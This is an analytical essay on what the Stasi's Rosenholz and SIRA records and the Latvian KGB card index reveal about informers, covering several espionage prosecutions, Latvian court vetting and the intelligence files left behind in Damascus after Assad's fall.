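Someone with a separate IM case and deliveries in SIRA may still not have known where the information was going. The HVA had a case called "Löwe" for Leo Wagner, a conservative member of parliament, and political information from him reached it between 1976 and 1983. But Wagner often talked to a journalist whom the HVA ran as an agent in another case. According to the agency's study, there is too little evidence that Wagner knowingly worked for the HVA, and he may have confided only in the journalist. The HVA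 graded most of its important Western agents as "reliable", but from 1980 it gave Wagner only the next grade down, which would make sense if it was getting his information second-hand.

### What a name on a card is worth

Müller-Enbergs estimates that about 6,000 West Germans worked for the HVA over its whole history. The CIA's discs contain 293,000 records of person cards. So if someone drew a card at random, the chance that it belonged to a West German agent would be

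6,000 ÷ 293,000 ≈ 2 per cent.

The HVA would have registered the other 98 per cent for some other reason. They include "several tens of thousands" of East Germans who helped it in various ways, so the 2 per cent figure does not apply to everyone in the index. For someone with a West German or West Berlin address, it is fairer to divide by the 157,000 cards on such people, which gives just under 4 per cent. The chance that an East German in the index had some involvement is much higher, at more than one in four if "several tens of thousands" means 30,000.

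The study of the West German parliament is a useful check on this arithmetic, because the agency looked up every member from 1949 to 1989. Of 2,190 members, 1,080 had an HVA registration during their time in office, most of them only because the HVA kept object cases on the political parties. Only 132 were registered in an IM case, and 52 of these were easily explained, generally because the member belonged to an agent's circle. The agency identified nine members as knowing recruits, which is less than 1 per cent of those with a registration and at most 7 per cent of those in an IM case. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, since the agency could not settle several cases from the 1950s and 1960s. In most of the nine cases, the Stasi's records would not have been enough without other evidence, such as court findings or the recruit's own admission.

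Politicians had misread these figures before. In 2008 the liberal FDP stated in a parliamentary motion that the Stasi had registered 43 members of the 1969–72 parliament as informers. The agency had not said this, and thought that at most five of them had knowingly worked for the Stasi.

### Cards that do not add up, and cards that are missing

Müller-Enbergs and Friis break the German copy down by where people lived, but their figures do not add up to the total they give.

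| Person cards in the German copy | Number |
|---|---|
| West Germans | 133,000 |
| West Berliners | 24,000 |
| East Germans | 112,000 |
| Citizens of other states | 121 |
| Sum of these groups | 269,121 |
| Published total | 293,000 |
| Unexplained | about 23,900 |

Duplicates explain about half of the difference. The Americans scanned some cards more than once. In 2005 Müller-Enbergs counted 13,000 extra copies, which leaves about 280,000 separate entries. Someone had also mixed in about 2,800 cards on the HVA's own staff from a different index. If these are missing from the breakdown, about 8,000 cards remain unexplained. Some of them may be for false identities or for people with no clear address. The number of foreigners is also uncertain. The CIA did not mean to send any cards on foreigners, and in 2005 Müller-Enbergs had found only 52.

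The shortfall barely affects the 2 per cent, which rises only to 2.2 if one divides by 269,121. It matters more that almost all surnames from "La" to "Li" are missing, including common ones like Lange and Lehmann. The exceptions are mostly double-barrelled names, because the HVA filed a card under each half. An agent called Lehmann may therefore have a case card, a statistical sheet and a long list of deliveries in SIRA, but no card in Rosenholz with his name on it.

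The Stasi's central index can sometimes fill such a gap. The agency found no Rosenholz card for Ludwig Erhard, the West German economics minister and later chancellor, but the central index had a card from 1954 with a number that led to an HVA case. The agency found 43 members of parliament in this way or through similar records. A different Stasi department had noted that the HVA had another 153 members on file, but usually without giving the registration number, so nobody can tell what kind of case it was.

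Many of the scans are scratched and stained. Some of the HVA's surviving originals are very clear, which suggests that the CIA had a copy of a copy. Whoever made the discs used software to sharpen the writing, which occasionally changed a letter in a name or a digit in a registration number. One wrong digit can lead an investigator to someone else's case. The agency has several scans of most cards, so it can usually correct these errors.

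Sources also disagree about when the film ends. In 2012 Müller-Enbergs and Friis gave December 1988. But Müller-Enbergs's 2005 article gives December 1987, with a few cards from the first week of 1988, and the agency's study dates the last case card to 5 January 1988. Müller-Enbergs also said January 1988 in a talk reported in Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2011). December 1988 is therefore probably a mistake, and the film covers almost none of the HVA's last two years.

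At least 6,000 people lack a person card for that reason, and about 5,600 case cards are also missing. SIRA makes up for most of the missing case cards, because its copy of that index runs into the first half of 1989, but it contains no real names. If the HVA recruited an agent in the summer of 1988, SIRA may still show the code name, the registration number and the officer in charge, but the card that linked the number to a person was probably shredded in the spring of 1990.

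## Who was caught through the index, and was it enough to convict?

After the Wall opened, investigators found the first East German agents without the index. According to *The "Rosenholz-Archives" Myth and Reality*, West German authorities arrested Alfred Spuhler, alias "Peter", in November 1989 and Gabriele Gast, alias "Gisela", in October 1990. Both worked for the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. The arrests based on the CIA's microfilm began in 1993.

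### Named by their own side

As the HVA dissolved, its officers faced unemployment and possibly prosecution. Their knowledge of agents had value to the West, and some changed sides. One of them, Colonel Karl-Christoph Großmann, led West German counter-intelligence to Gast. In 1991 a Munich court sentenced her to six years and nine months in prison.

It is less clear how investigators found Spuhler. They arrested him before citizens had entered any Stasi office and weeks before the last firm trace of the microfilm in East Berlin, so it is very unlikely that the files or the index led to him. That leaves ordinary counter-intelligence work or a source inside the HVA.

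An officer who changed sides could only give away what he knew, and the HVA deliberately limited that. *Die HV A und ihre Militärspionage* (Müller-Enbergs, 2021) describes pairs of officers who shared a room without knowing what the other was working on. Two sections could each run a source in the same Western institution without either section head knowing about the other's source. Even Markus Wolf relied on summaries rather than case files, although he met a few sources in person, including Gast.

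The HVA's evaluators had a wider view, but they generally knew sources only by code name. Heinz Busch, the deputy head of the evaluation department, provided the first lead on a Norwegian journalist code-named "Lanze". Investigators learned the journalist's real name only when the CIA gave Norway copies of the cards.

### The search for "Topas"

Rainer Rupp studied economics in Mainz and was active in the student movement. He testified at his trial that in 1967 he was 50 pfennigs short for a bowl of goulash, and a man at the next table paid the difference. The man was recruiting for the HVA. Müller-Enbergs dates Rupp's formal recruitment to 1969, in East Berlin. His recruiters first told him that he would work for a documentation centre on Nazi war crimes, but he soon learned that this was untrue.

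Rupp moved to Brussels and in 1972 married Ann-Christine Brown, a British secretary at NATO. She passed on documents too, under the code name "Türkis" (turquoise). Rupp joined NATO's economics directorate in January 1977. He also occasionally spent a week on duty in NATO's situation centre, where he could see reports from the member states' intelligence services. He photographed documents at home and hid the film in objects such as a screw-top beer can. For urgent messages he had a modified pocket calculator that could send coded text from a telephone box.

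In March 1979 the HVA withdrew another of its NATO sources, a secretary named Ursel Lorenzen, partly because Werner Stiller had just defected. Rupp stayed and became the HVA's only source in a NATO directorate with access to documents of this quality. When he was in danger himself in 1993, the HVA, which might have warned him, no longer existed.

Counts of what Rupp delivered vary. Müller-Enbergs finds 1,064 items in SIRA, while *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality* gives at least 1,047, of which the HVA graded 282 "very valuable". Prosecutors said Rupp had checked out 1,737 documents between 1977 and 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (1994). That number presumably comes from NATO's lending records. He may not have passed on everything he borrowed, so the figures don't contradict each other.

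The material included plans for the use of nuclear weapons and MC 161, an annual study in which NATO set out what it knew about the Warsaw Pact's forces. Most of it went straight to the KGB. The presiding judge said the material would have been "decisive" in a war.

Rupp sees his work differently. The Berliner titled its interview with him *The spy who saved the world*, presumably referring to November 1983, when NATO practised its procedures for nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. Moscow asked its sources whether a real attack was coming, and Rupp, as "Topas", reported that it was not. It is doubtful that his report made any difference. Müller-Enbergs notes that, according to existing research, the Soviet Politburo's minutes show no sign that it discussed such a danger at the time.

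West German authorities had known since 1990 that East Germany had an outstanding source called "Topas". But the officers who could have named him refused to, and investigators at first looked for a whole ring of spies. They identified Topas as Rupp only after the CIA let them read its microfilm, which listed him under registration number XV 333/69. In 1993 Bernd Schmidbauer, who coordinated Germany's intelligence services, announced that he had obtained hidden Stasi files that would let investigators pursue 2,000 more cases. He was probably referring to the 1,929 cards that German officers had copied by hand.

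He did not say where the files came from. An extract from a book sympathetic to Rupp, published by Eulenspiegel (2013), quotes a *Spiegel* report from that summer. According to the magazine, the chancellor's office and counter-intelligence had spent weeks encouraging rumours that the KGB had delivered them, to hide the American source.

Police arrested the Rupps in July 1993, while they were on holiday in Germany. In November 1994 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced Rupp to 12 years for treason. His wife received a suspended sentence of 22 months, and two former Stasi officers received suspended sentences of two years each. Rupp said he had acted out of conviction and taken no money for the secrets, but the court concluded that the couple had received the equivalent of more than 300,000 euros.

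The index led investigators to Rupp, but we can't know whether it would have been enough to convict him, because he confessed. He cooperated with the prosecutors to protect his wife. If he had denied everything, the prosecutors would have had cards showing that the HVA had registered him, and NATO's record of what he had borrowed. They could not yet have used SIRA to show what reached East Berlin.

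### The prosecutions in Germany

By the time of Rupp's trial, several convicted spies had filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court. They argued that they had obeyed East German law and that a united Germany could not punish them for it afterwards. Rupp couldn't use this argument, because he was a West German who had broken West German law.

The court ruled on 15 May 1995, by five votes to three. It did not accept that East German espionage had been lawful from the West German point of view. But espionage is unusual, because every state punishes other states' spies while employing its own. East German officers had been safe from prosecution as long as they stayed at home, and they lost that protection only because their state ceased to exist. The majority therefore considered it disproportionate to punish East German citizens who had worked only from East German soil, or from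 other countries where they had been equally safe. For officers who had travelled to the West to meet agents, as Rupp's did about once a year, the courts had to weigh each case individually.

The ruling removed the basis for Markus Wolf's 1993 treason conviction, which had carried a six-year sentence. It did not protect the West Germans his service had recruited, so many agents still faced trial after the officers who had directed them were safe from prosecution. A defender of the ruling could reply that only the agents had betrayed their own country. The ruling also covered only what officers had done for East Germany, so it would not have helped Lothar Ziemer, an HVA officer convicted of working with the KGB after unification.

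Time limits on prosecution protected many of the agents. German law distinguishes between working for a foreign intelligence service, which normally carries up to five years in prison, and treason, which involves betraying a state secret. Prosecutors have five years to pursue the first offence and twenty to pursue the second. Some formal steps, such as a first interrogation, restart the period, but the total cannot exceed twice its original length.

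Suppose one agent stopped working in 1984 and another in December 1989, and neither passed on a state secret. The time limit for prosecuting the first expired before unification. For the second, it ran until the end of 1994, or the end of 1999 at the latest if investigators had acted in time to extend it. The notes from Washington arrived in 1993, early enough to prosecute the second agent, but the CD-ROMs of 2000 to 2003 came too late for both.

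After that, only treason could still lead to a trial, and the index was least useful for proving it, because prosecutors had to identify a particular secret and show that the person had handed it over. SIRA's lists of titles could help, but the document itself was often gone.

Altogether, federal prosecutors investigated roughly 3,000 West Germans for spying for East Germany. They charged several hundred, and the courts convicted about one in ten of those investigated. Most sentences were two years or less, which German courts can suspend, so Rupp's 12-year sentence was unusually long.

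There were about twice as many investigations as there were West Germans active as HVA agents at the end of the 1980s, a number Müller-Enbergs and Friis put at 1,500. The suspects must therefore have included many who had stopped earlier, had worked for another part of the Stasi or had never been agents. A real agent could escape conviction because a time limit had passed or proof was lacking, so the low conviction rate does not show how often the index was wrong.

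### Two men and a woman in Washington

American prosecutors had HVA records naming Theresa Squillacote and her husband Kurt Stand, but no evidence that either had ever given the HVA a secret document. The fullest account is the appeal ruling, Traxler's *United States of America v. Theresa Marie Squillacote* (2000), which sets out the facts in the light most favourable to the government, as is usual after a conviction.

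Stand's parents had fled Nazi Germany for the United States and stayed in touch with friends in East Germany. When he was about 18, his father introduced him to Ziemer, who ran a section of the HVA's department for North America. Stand mainly recruited others, bringing in a college friend, James Clark, in 1976 and Squillacote a few years later. The HVA trained all three to detect surveillance, decode radio messages from Cuba and photograph documents. According to its records, it paid them more than 40,000 dollars between 1985 and 1989, mostly for travel.

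Clark obtained classified papers through friends in the State Department and passed them on. Squillacote went to law school at the HVA's suggestion and spent years trying to get a job with access to secrets. She found one at the Department of Defense in 1991, a year after East Germany ceased to exist.

The three stayed in touch with Ziemer, who now worked with the KGB. When German authorities arrested him in April 1992, the three learned that Western services were looking for two men and a woman in Washington and knew some of their code names. They believed that Ziemer and his former colleagues would not give them away. The search for "Topas" had reached the same stage, where investigators had code names but had not identified the people behind them.

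Investigators identified the suspects from the records. According to the defence's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2000), a request to the Supreme Court to hear the case, the investigation began after the United States bought the records from an undisclosed source for cash. They included "true name" cards with addresses, and "agent data sheets" with code names and assignments. These match the person cards and statistical sheets in Rosenholz so closely that they almost certainly came from the same film.

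The data sheet on Squillacote described her as a "developmental agent" to be placed in the central government. Stand appeared as a source on American trade unions. Even if the sheets were entirely accurate, they described one person who was not yet in position and another whose target was not military.

The FBI therefore watched them. The defence says that extensive surveillance before 1996 produced no evidence that secrets were passed. In January 1996 the FBI obtained the first of more than 20 authorisations from the court that oversees intelligence surveillance. The FBI monitored the couple's home and telephone calls for 550 consecutive days.

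The FBI learned that Squillacote was looking for a new sponsor. In 1995 she had written under a false name to Ronnie Kasrils, South Africa's deputy defence minister and a senior Communist, hoping he would understand what she left unsaid. He sent her a Christmas card. FBI psychologists and agents then drew up a profile that covered her depression and the recent end of her affair with Ziemer, and advised how to exploit them. It recommended a letter that appeared to come from Kasrils, a roundabout route to the first meeting to make it exciting, and an undercover agent who was friendly but slightly aloof.

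The letter reached her in September 1996, and in October she met a man she believed was a South African intelligence officer. At their second meeting, on 5 January 1997, she gave him four secret documents, three on defence planning from the Pentagon and one from the CIA. The FBI arrested her, Stand and Clark in October 1997. It searched the couple's house and found a miniature camera, a roll of film hidden in a doll and extra copies of two of the documents.

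### What the jury and the judges made of it

Clark pleaded guilty to conspiracy and testified against his friends. A jury convicted Squillacote and Stand of conspiring to pass on defence information, attempting to pass it on and obtaining it. It also convicted Squillacote of making false statements. According to the *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, she received 21 years and 10 months in prison, and Stand received 17 years and 6 months. Her sentence was nearly ten years longer than Rupp's, although the only secrets the government proved she handed over went to the FBI.

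The charges of obtaining information and attempting to pass it on rested on the four documents of 1997, which no East German card could have replaced. But the East German records, which had started the investigation, were also evidence at the trial. The appeal judges thought they were perhaps some of the most damaging evidence presented, and the defence had tried hard to keep them out.

The defence argued that nobody had shown the records to be genuine. The judges were satisfied with a certificate from Dirk Dörrenberg, a department head in German counter-intelligence who had compared the records with duplicates of the originals, and the German embassy's confirmation of his position. The defence also called the records hearsay, because the people who wrote them were not in court. American law makes an exception for statements that conspirators make to further their conspiracy, and the judges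 applied it to the HVA's paperwork. Many of the sheets had no date or signature, but their Stasi registration number helped the court connect them to others that Ziemer had signed.

The defence also objected that the government had bought the records from unidentified sellers and that the Stasi archive in Berlin did not have them. The judges let the jury decide how far to trust the records. That seems reasonable here, because Clark's testimony and Squillacote's own remarks to the undercover agent confirmed much of what the records contained. Without that evidence, the jury would have had little to check them against.

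The couple's main defence was entrapment. Under American law, if the government induces someone to commit a crime, it must prove that the person was already disposed to commit it. Psychiatrists testified for the defence that the FBI had exploited Squillacote's illness. The judges accepted that some kinds of persuasion can count as inducement, but called the evidence of her disposition overwhelming. She had trained with the HVA and had approached a convicted spy and Kasrils on her own initiative. She had also obtained one of the four documents before she met the undercover agent.

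The two sides disagree on how much he pushed her. The ruling states that he never asked for documents, while the petition claims that at the first meeting he insisted on something his side "didn't have access to". He could have said this without mentioning documents, but she might easily have understood it as a request for them.

The appeal judges also rejected these objections:

| Objection | Answer |
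|---|---|
| The FBI listened to two calls with Squillacote's therapists and may have used them in its profile | The calls were confidential, but the Constitution does not protect them, so evidence that came from them was admissible |
| The defence never saw the applications for surveillance | The judges read them in private and found sufficient grounds in each, although East Germany no longer existed |
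| Much of the information in the four documents was public | A government's own secret estimates have a value that unofficial reports on the same subject lack |
| FBI agents stayed in the house overnight, although the warrant allowed searches only by day | They guarded the house at night and did not search it |
| The South African contact had nothing to do with the East German conspiracy | The same people were using the same training for a similar purpose |
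| Squillacote had drawn Stand in after the FBI had induced her | Only inducement by a government agent counts as entrapment |

The judges' answer on surveillance is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because the judges said explaining it would harm national security. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2001.

### Suspected in Denmark and Norway

Just before Christmas 1999, Danish police arrested a European Commission civil servant in his mother's flat in Copenhagen. They suspected him of being "Lenz", registration number XV 6991/75, and his mother of being "Nelly". He denied everything. The authorities held him for about a hundred days while they considered a trial, then released him without one. He returned to the Commission and later represented the EU in Bulgaria during that country's membership talks.

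Müller-Enbergs and Friis find his denial unconvincing and write that the Rosenholz material and German memoirs confirm the suspicion. But no court has tested that evidence, and a memoir by a former HVA officer cannot replace a witness whom the defence can question. They add that a tabloid began publishing information from the files about a year after Danish counter-intelligence received it, possibly because the service had leaked it.

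There was much more evidence in the Norwegian case. The CIA's cards pointed to Stein Viksveen, a journalist at the newspaper *Stavanger Aftenblad* who had studied in West Berlin from 1961 and later worked in Brussels. Once SIRA could be read, it showed 513 deliveries from "Lanze", mainly on security policy and Norwegian politicians. Surviving accounts recorded payments of about 48,500 kroner (some 6,000 euros).

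In January 2001, 13 witnesses gave evidence in Berlin and Dresden, including five of the officers who had handled "Lanze". One officer, Manfred Elisath, admitted recruiting "Lanze" in 1962, but only one, Edgar Gattlitz, identified "Lanze" as Viksveen. The authorities dropped the case in November 2001 for lack of evidence.

Viksveen has always denied being an agent. He suggests that a friend, Max Strobl, passed on what he said in conversation, and that HVA officers listed him as a fictitious agent to pocket the expenses. The first explanation can cover only the early years, because Strobl died in 1971 and Werner Großmann, the HVA's last head, wrote in his memoirs that "Lanze" delivered until 1989. The second is harder to dismiss, because a considerable share of the reports may have come from articles by one of Viksveen's colleagues, which an officer could have copied from the newspaper. But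 several handlers would have had to keep up the pretence, for payments that averaged about 1,800 kroner a year.

Müller-Enbergs seems undecided about the evidence. He calls it clear to an expert though legally insufficient, but then writes that such material is at best good enough for reporting a suspicion. The second judgement is safer. The records make it very likely that the HVA had a case called "Lanze" with Viksveen's name attached to it. But a criminal court would also have had to be sure that he knew whom he was dealing with, and the case file that might have settled that question was not available.

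## What did the falls of the Soviet Union and Assad's Syria expose?

The fall of a regime does not always expose its secret networks. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, but the KGB's successors in Moscow kept its files on foreign agents, and those files are still closed. In Latvia the new authorities seized an index of the KGB's recruits and kept it from the public for 27 years. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's intelligence officers fled in December 2024 and left papers on their desks, but the records made public so far are mostly about victims and officials rather than informers.

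### Why Moscow's files stayed closed

The KGB ended, but Russia kept most of its parts. The foreign branch became the Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), and the domestic branches eventually became the FSB. Both inherited officers, buildings and archives. No citizens' committee moved into the headquarters, and Russia passed no equivalent of the Stasi Records Act. In *Alexander Vassiliev’s Notebooks*, the American historians Haynes and Klehr (2009) expected the archives to stay closed for many more years, probably decades.

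A surviving service has good reasons to keep its files closed. Some of the KGB's agents were still working after the Soviet Union fell. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985 and continued with its successor, the SVR, until his arrest in 1994. If the SVR had opened its files, it would have lost such agents and frightened off potential recruits. The HVA's officers, by contrast, no longer had a service that could guard the archive or punish a colleague who sold it.

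### What came out of Moscow anyway

After a failed coup in August 1991, the Russian government took over the Communist Party's archives and opened much of them to researchers. They included the papers of the Communist International, or Comintern, through which Moscow directed Communist parties abroad until 1943. These papers and the files of the American Communist Party revealed some details of Soviet espionage in the United States. But according to Haynes and Klehr, who wrote two books based on them, they contained only what the KGB and its military counterpart, the GRU, had passed to party bodies, a tiny fraction of the KGB's activity. The Venona decrypts, a few thousand wartime Soviet intelligence cables that the United States released in the mid-1990s, came from American codebreaking, not from the Soviet collapse.

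Much more came from the SVR's own files, through a publishing deal. In the early 1990s the SVR wanted good publicity and agreed to help the American publisher Crown with a series of books on Soviet intelligence. Each book was to pair a serving or retired KGB officer with a Western author. In 1993 the SVR's press officer approached Alexander Vassiliev, who had left the KGB in 1990 to become a journalist. Vassiliev and the American historian Allen Weinstein wrote about the KGB's work in the United States.

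From early 1994 to early 1996 Vassiliev read files from the 1930s to the early 1950s. He saw many operational files, some personal files on officers and sources, and the first volume on "Enormous", the KGB's operation against the American atomic bomb project. He could not photocopy anything, but he could copy out as much as he liked by hand. These notes were for his use only. For Weinstein he had to write summaries that, with some exceptions, gave sources' cover names instead of their real names. A committee of senior SVR officers checked each summary.

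Crown ran into financial trouble and cancelled the contract in 1995. By then the SVR had less need of good publicity, and a Communist seemed likely to win the 1996 presidential election. After Communist officers in the SVR threatened him, Vassiliev moved to London. He took the summaries on computer disks but left his notebooks with friends because he feared a search at the airport. Weinstein used the summaries for *The Haunted Wood* (1999). In 2001 the friends sent the notebooks to London by courier.

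The notebooks became public in 2009 and run to 1,115 pages, with a long list matching cover names to real names. Some of the names belong to sources whom American and British counter-intelligence had never identified, and others correct mistaken identifications. The Wilson Center's *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and the Documentation of Soviet Intelligence Operations* says the notebooks also contain important new information on the cases of Alger Hiss and of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. A jury convicted Hiss, a State Department official, of perjury in 1950 after he denied passing documents to a Soviet courier. The United States executed the Rosenbergs for espionage in 1953.

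Nobody outside Russian intelligence can compare the notebooks with the originals. Haynes and Klehr, who wrote a book with Vassiliev, are confident the notebooks are genuine because they fit other sources. For example, some cables that the Venona codebreakers could only partly read appear in full in his notes. The page *Alexander Vassiliev*, on a website devoted to the Hiss case, calls the notebooks important but somewhat unreliable, and says they contain relatively little about Hiss. Copying errors are likely, as Haynes and Klehr admit. But it probably matters more that the SVR decided which files Vassiliev saw, so we can't conclude anything from someone's absence from the notebooks.

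The notebooks were also published too late to expose a working network. Hardly anyone was left to arrest, since a source who was 30 in 1945 would have been 94 by then. Historians still learned a great deal from them.

A second set of notes left Russia without the SVR's permission. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly took notes on files he handled at work and typed them up after he retired in 1984. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, brought him and ten volumes of notes to the West in 1992. Readers in Cambridge can now see edited Russian versions, according to The Moscow Times, though his original manuscripts remain closed.

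### What the KGB left in the republics

The KGB also had offices in each of the Soviet republics, and it lost control of the buildings when the republics became independent. It had prepared for this in the Baltic states, where officers began gradually removing and destroying files in 1990, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Fate of Former KGB Agents in Latvia* (2018). But after the August 1991 coup failed, other countries recognised Baltic independence sooner than the KGB had expected. Officers in Vilnius and Tallinn, the Lithuanian and Estonian capitals, rushed to burn what was left. In Riga, the Latvian authorities seized an index of recruits before KGB officers could burn it.

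The Moscow Times' *Latvian Premier Defends Publication of KGB Files to Seek Closure* (2019) reports that Latvia did not get all of the KGB's files, because the KGB had already destroyed some of the most sensitive ones or moved them to Russia. Russia, the old sponsor's successor, therefore still has names of informers that Latvia, where they live, lacks, which is the reverse of what happened with the HVA.

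Estonia and Lithuania had far fewer records to work from. In 2013, a Lithuanian commission began publishing about 1,700 names of former KGB people, most of them from the 1950s. The KGB presumably cared less about removing names that were already forty years old. With so few recent records, both countries relied partly on offering secrecy to people who confessed.

In Ukraine, the republic's KGB became the new state's security service, the SBU, which kept the archive. Access remained limited until a 2015 law gave the public a general right to see it. A successor service can therefore lose control of the files if the state it serves later turns against the old regime.

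### What the Latvian cards contain

The Latvian index is known as the "Cheka bags", after an early name for the Soviet secret police and the cloth postal bags that held the cards. Unlike the Stasi's F 16 and F 22 cards, each card gives a person's real name and code name together. It also records which officer recruited them, when and where.

The KGB used the word "agent" for everyone in the index. Krēsliņš (2021), in *Card Index of Former Latvian SSR KGB Agents*, points out that some worked for foreign intelligence and were agents in the usual sense, while many others were informers who reported what people said in their kitchens. The agents also included people who coordinated other recruits and people who provided flats for secret meetings, according to *What are the KGB files?* by Latvia's public broadcaster, LSM.

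Counts of the cards vary widely. Older accounts give 4,500 or 4,600, while Krēsliņš writes that the published index contained more than 7,000 cards on agents. The broadcaster Belsat reports over 10,000 cards in alphabetical order and another 4,141 in a statistical index that repeats some names. The alphabetical cards cover people the KGB had dropped, people still active in the late 1980s, people planning to go abroad, and people the KGB might have tried to recruit in a war. The lower counts may therefore be closer to the number of recruits, and the higher ones to the number of cards.

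The authorities also seized 53 journals in which the KGB had recorded each new card. All the cards match the journals in the right order, which is good evidence that nobody added a forged card, but someone could still have removed cards. Krēsliņš thinks the first and largest "cleaning" of the index most likely took place during the takeover in August 1991, amid deliberately created chaos. If the journals are complete, they should still contain an entry for any missing card, but that entry may be of little use if it does not identify the person.

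Even a genuine card doesn't show that the person named on it did anything. Indulis Zālīte, who headed the centre that looked after the cards, estimated that only about 30 per cent of the KGB's recruits were active informers. If that is right, an index of 4,500 people contains about 1,350 active informers and more than 3,000 people who did little or nothing.

To find out what someone did, researchers have to use Delta, a KGB database that technicians have partly recovered. It contains summaries of informers' reports and records of conversations, but identifies the informers only by code names. According to *Delayed Truth* (Pettai, 2019), a team led by the journalist Jānis Domburs matched these code names and personal case numbers with the cards and identified a few dozen people who had repeatedly given the KGB information. One informer, code-named "Stirlitz", reported that fellow students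 organised trips to battlefields of the Latvian national army and spoke contemptuously of Russians.

This method is much like matching Rosenholz with SIRA, except that Delta often contains the substance of a report and not just its title. The journalists found so few people because they needed both a card and a surviving report, and the KGB had destroyed part of the database.

### How the courts ruled

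Latvia used the cards long before it published them. Candidates in the 1993 parliamentary election had to sign a statement that they had never worked for the KGB, but after the election the commission in charge of the files announced that five of the new members were named in them. One of the five, foreign minister Georgs Andrejevs, admitted in an open letter that he had cooperated for the sake of his medical career, but said he had not reported on colleagues. He resigned in June 1994. The other four denied cooperating, and in each case a court found no evidence that they had knowingly done so.

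A law of May 1994 turned this into a regular procedure. A government centre, which from 1996 belonged to one of the country's security services, the SAB, checked candidates against the files. Anyone who disputed a finding could try to clear their name. Stukans describes how a case runs:

1. A specially authorised prosecutor tries to establish when, where and how the person cooperated, and whether they knew what they were doing.
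2. The prosecutor writes an opinion and shows it to the person along with the evidence.
3. If the person admits cooperating and asks for the case to end, the prosecutor closes it.
4. Otherwise the case goes to the local court, which examines the evidence and decides whether the person knowingly cooperated.

According to Pettai, 385 people asked to have their names cleared between 1994 and 2018, and 309 of their cases reached the courts. The courts established cooperation in 15 of these, or 4.85 per cent.

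In one case, the card recorded that the KGB had recruited a man born in 1964 as an agent on 16 June 1989, with the code name "Liepa" (linden tree). A witness who seems to have been a KGB officer testified that the man had given him no reports and signed no agreement with him. The court had no report, receipt or signature, and nobody who remembered working with the man, and it decided that his cooperation was unproven.

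The courts very likely cleared some people whom the index had correctly listed as informers. If Zālīte's 30 per cent applied to the people in these 309 cases, about 93 of them would have been active informers, six times the 15 that the courts found. That estimate may be too high, because people who had done nothing were probably more likely to go to court, but this is very unlikely to account for so wide a gap. People who admitted cooperating could also end their case before it reached a judge, and those who did are not among the 15.

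Better records made some difference. Jarinovska (2019) compared cases by the documents available in them. In cases with a card from an additional index, then still unpublished, the share of people who admitted cooperation was about 24 percentage points higher, the share of court findings against them was about 11 points higher, and the share of cases that ended without proof of cooperation was 32 points lower. She concludes that the documents available had no decisive influence on the outcome, but these figures seem to contradict that, at least for this index. The extra card may have worked mainly by persuading people that there was no point in denying cooperation. Prosecutors may also have had stronger evidence of other kinds in these cases.

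The checks on candidates continue. In 2022 seven candidates for parliament were named in KGB files, but all seven could run, according to The Baltic Times' *All seven MP candidates whose names can be found in KGB files* (2022). The files did not list them as agents, and courts had already ruled that four had not cooperated. Before the 2026 election, four candidates declared on their own forms that they had worked with Soviet or foreign security services, according to BNN's *Četri Saeimas kandidāti deklarējuši sadarbību ar PSRS vai ārvalstu drošības dienestiem* (2026).

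### Twenty-seven years in the bags

The Latvian parliament, the Saeima, voted once in 2004 and twice in 2006 to publish the whole index. President Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga vetoed publication each time, because the state did not know enough about what the people listed had done. Others feared a witch-hunt, and some suspected that the KGB had left the cards behind to divide the country.

Supporters replied that victims had a right to know who had informed on them, and that publication would stop Russia from blackmailing former informers. The second argument was reasonable, because officers had taken files to Russia and the SVR or FSB might know names that Latvians did not. But publishing the bags could protect only the people whose cards were in them, and Russia could still blackmail someone whose card had gone to Moscow.

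In 2014 parliament decided to open the files by the end of 2018, after a commission of historians and lawyers had studied them. The commission had a budget of more than 700,000 euros, but for most of its time it lacked unrestricted access to the cards and Delta, its main subject. The SAB granted that access to eight of the commission's researchers only in early 2018. In their report, they acknowledged that the material could not prove what individuals had done, but still recommended full disclosure.

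The National Archives put scans of the cards online in December 2018. Readers had to register with a personal identity number, although LSM's *First batch of Latvia's KGB archives published online* reports that false details also worked. In May 2019 parliament voted to release the additional index too, according to Saeima's *Additional card index of KGB agents and other KGB documents*. Only researchers and journalists could still use Delta, so most people could look up whether a neighbour had a card but not what the neighbour had reported.

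The names in Latvia's KGB files included the chief justice of the Supreme Court and a former prime minister, Ivars Godmanis, according to RFE/RL's *New Latvian Archives Show Ex-PM, Top Judge Had Ties To KGB* (2018). The head of the National Archives stressed that only a court could establish whether someone had collaborated. Godmanis said the KGB had made his card without his knowledge.

Some of the people in the index had worked for independence. All three presenters of *Labvakar*, a television programme that helped stir the independence movement in the late 1980s, had cards. The last head of the Latvian KGB told parliament in August 1991 that 37 of the members who had voted for independence had worked or cooperated with his service. He had an obvious interest in embarrassing them, but if the number is even roughly right, many of the KGB's recruits did little to keep the Soviet Union together.

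No witch-hunt followed the index's publication in 2018. Krēsliņš found that most of the public was indifferent or unsurprised, and that most people in the index said nothing. The president may still have been right to veto publication in 2004, when many of the people named were younger and still in important posts. By 2018 the most recent cards were nearly thirty years old, and vetting had already dealt with the most likely political scandals.

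### Syria: files without a list

Assad's fall was much faster. He flew to Moscow the night before rebel forces led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) took Damascus on 8 December 2024. Intelligence staff fled their offices, and the rebels took over the buildings and the papers in them. According to OCCRP's *Documents Found After the Fall of Assad Show Syrian Intelligence Spying*, HTS let journalists and researchers search and photograph the files but not remove them. Feras Dalatey, a Syrian reporter who visited the headquarters of the General Intelligence Directorate on 20 December, found its file on SIRAJ, a group of investigative journalists.

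Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* examined and photographed more than 1,000 pages in the Kafr Sousa security complex in Damascus. Protagon's *Χαφιεδισμός, συλλήψεις και βασανιστήρια στη Συρία του Ασαντ*, a Greek summary of their report, describes some files in a hidden store and others stacked in the offices among weapons, empty whisky bottles and tea glasses. The officers clearly had no time to clear their desks, let alone sort the cards of a central registry by hand, as the HVA did.

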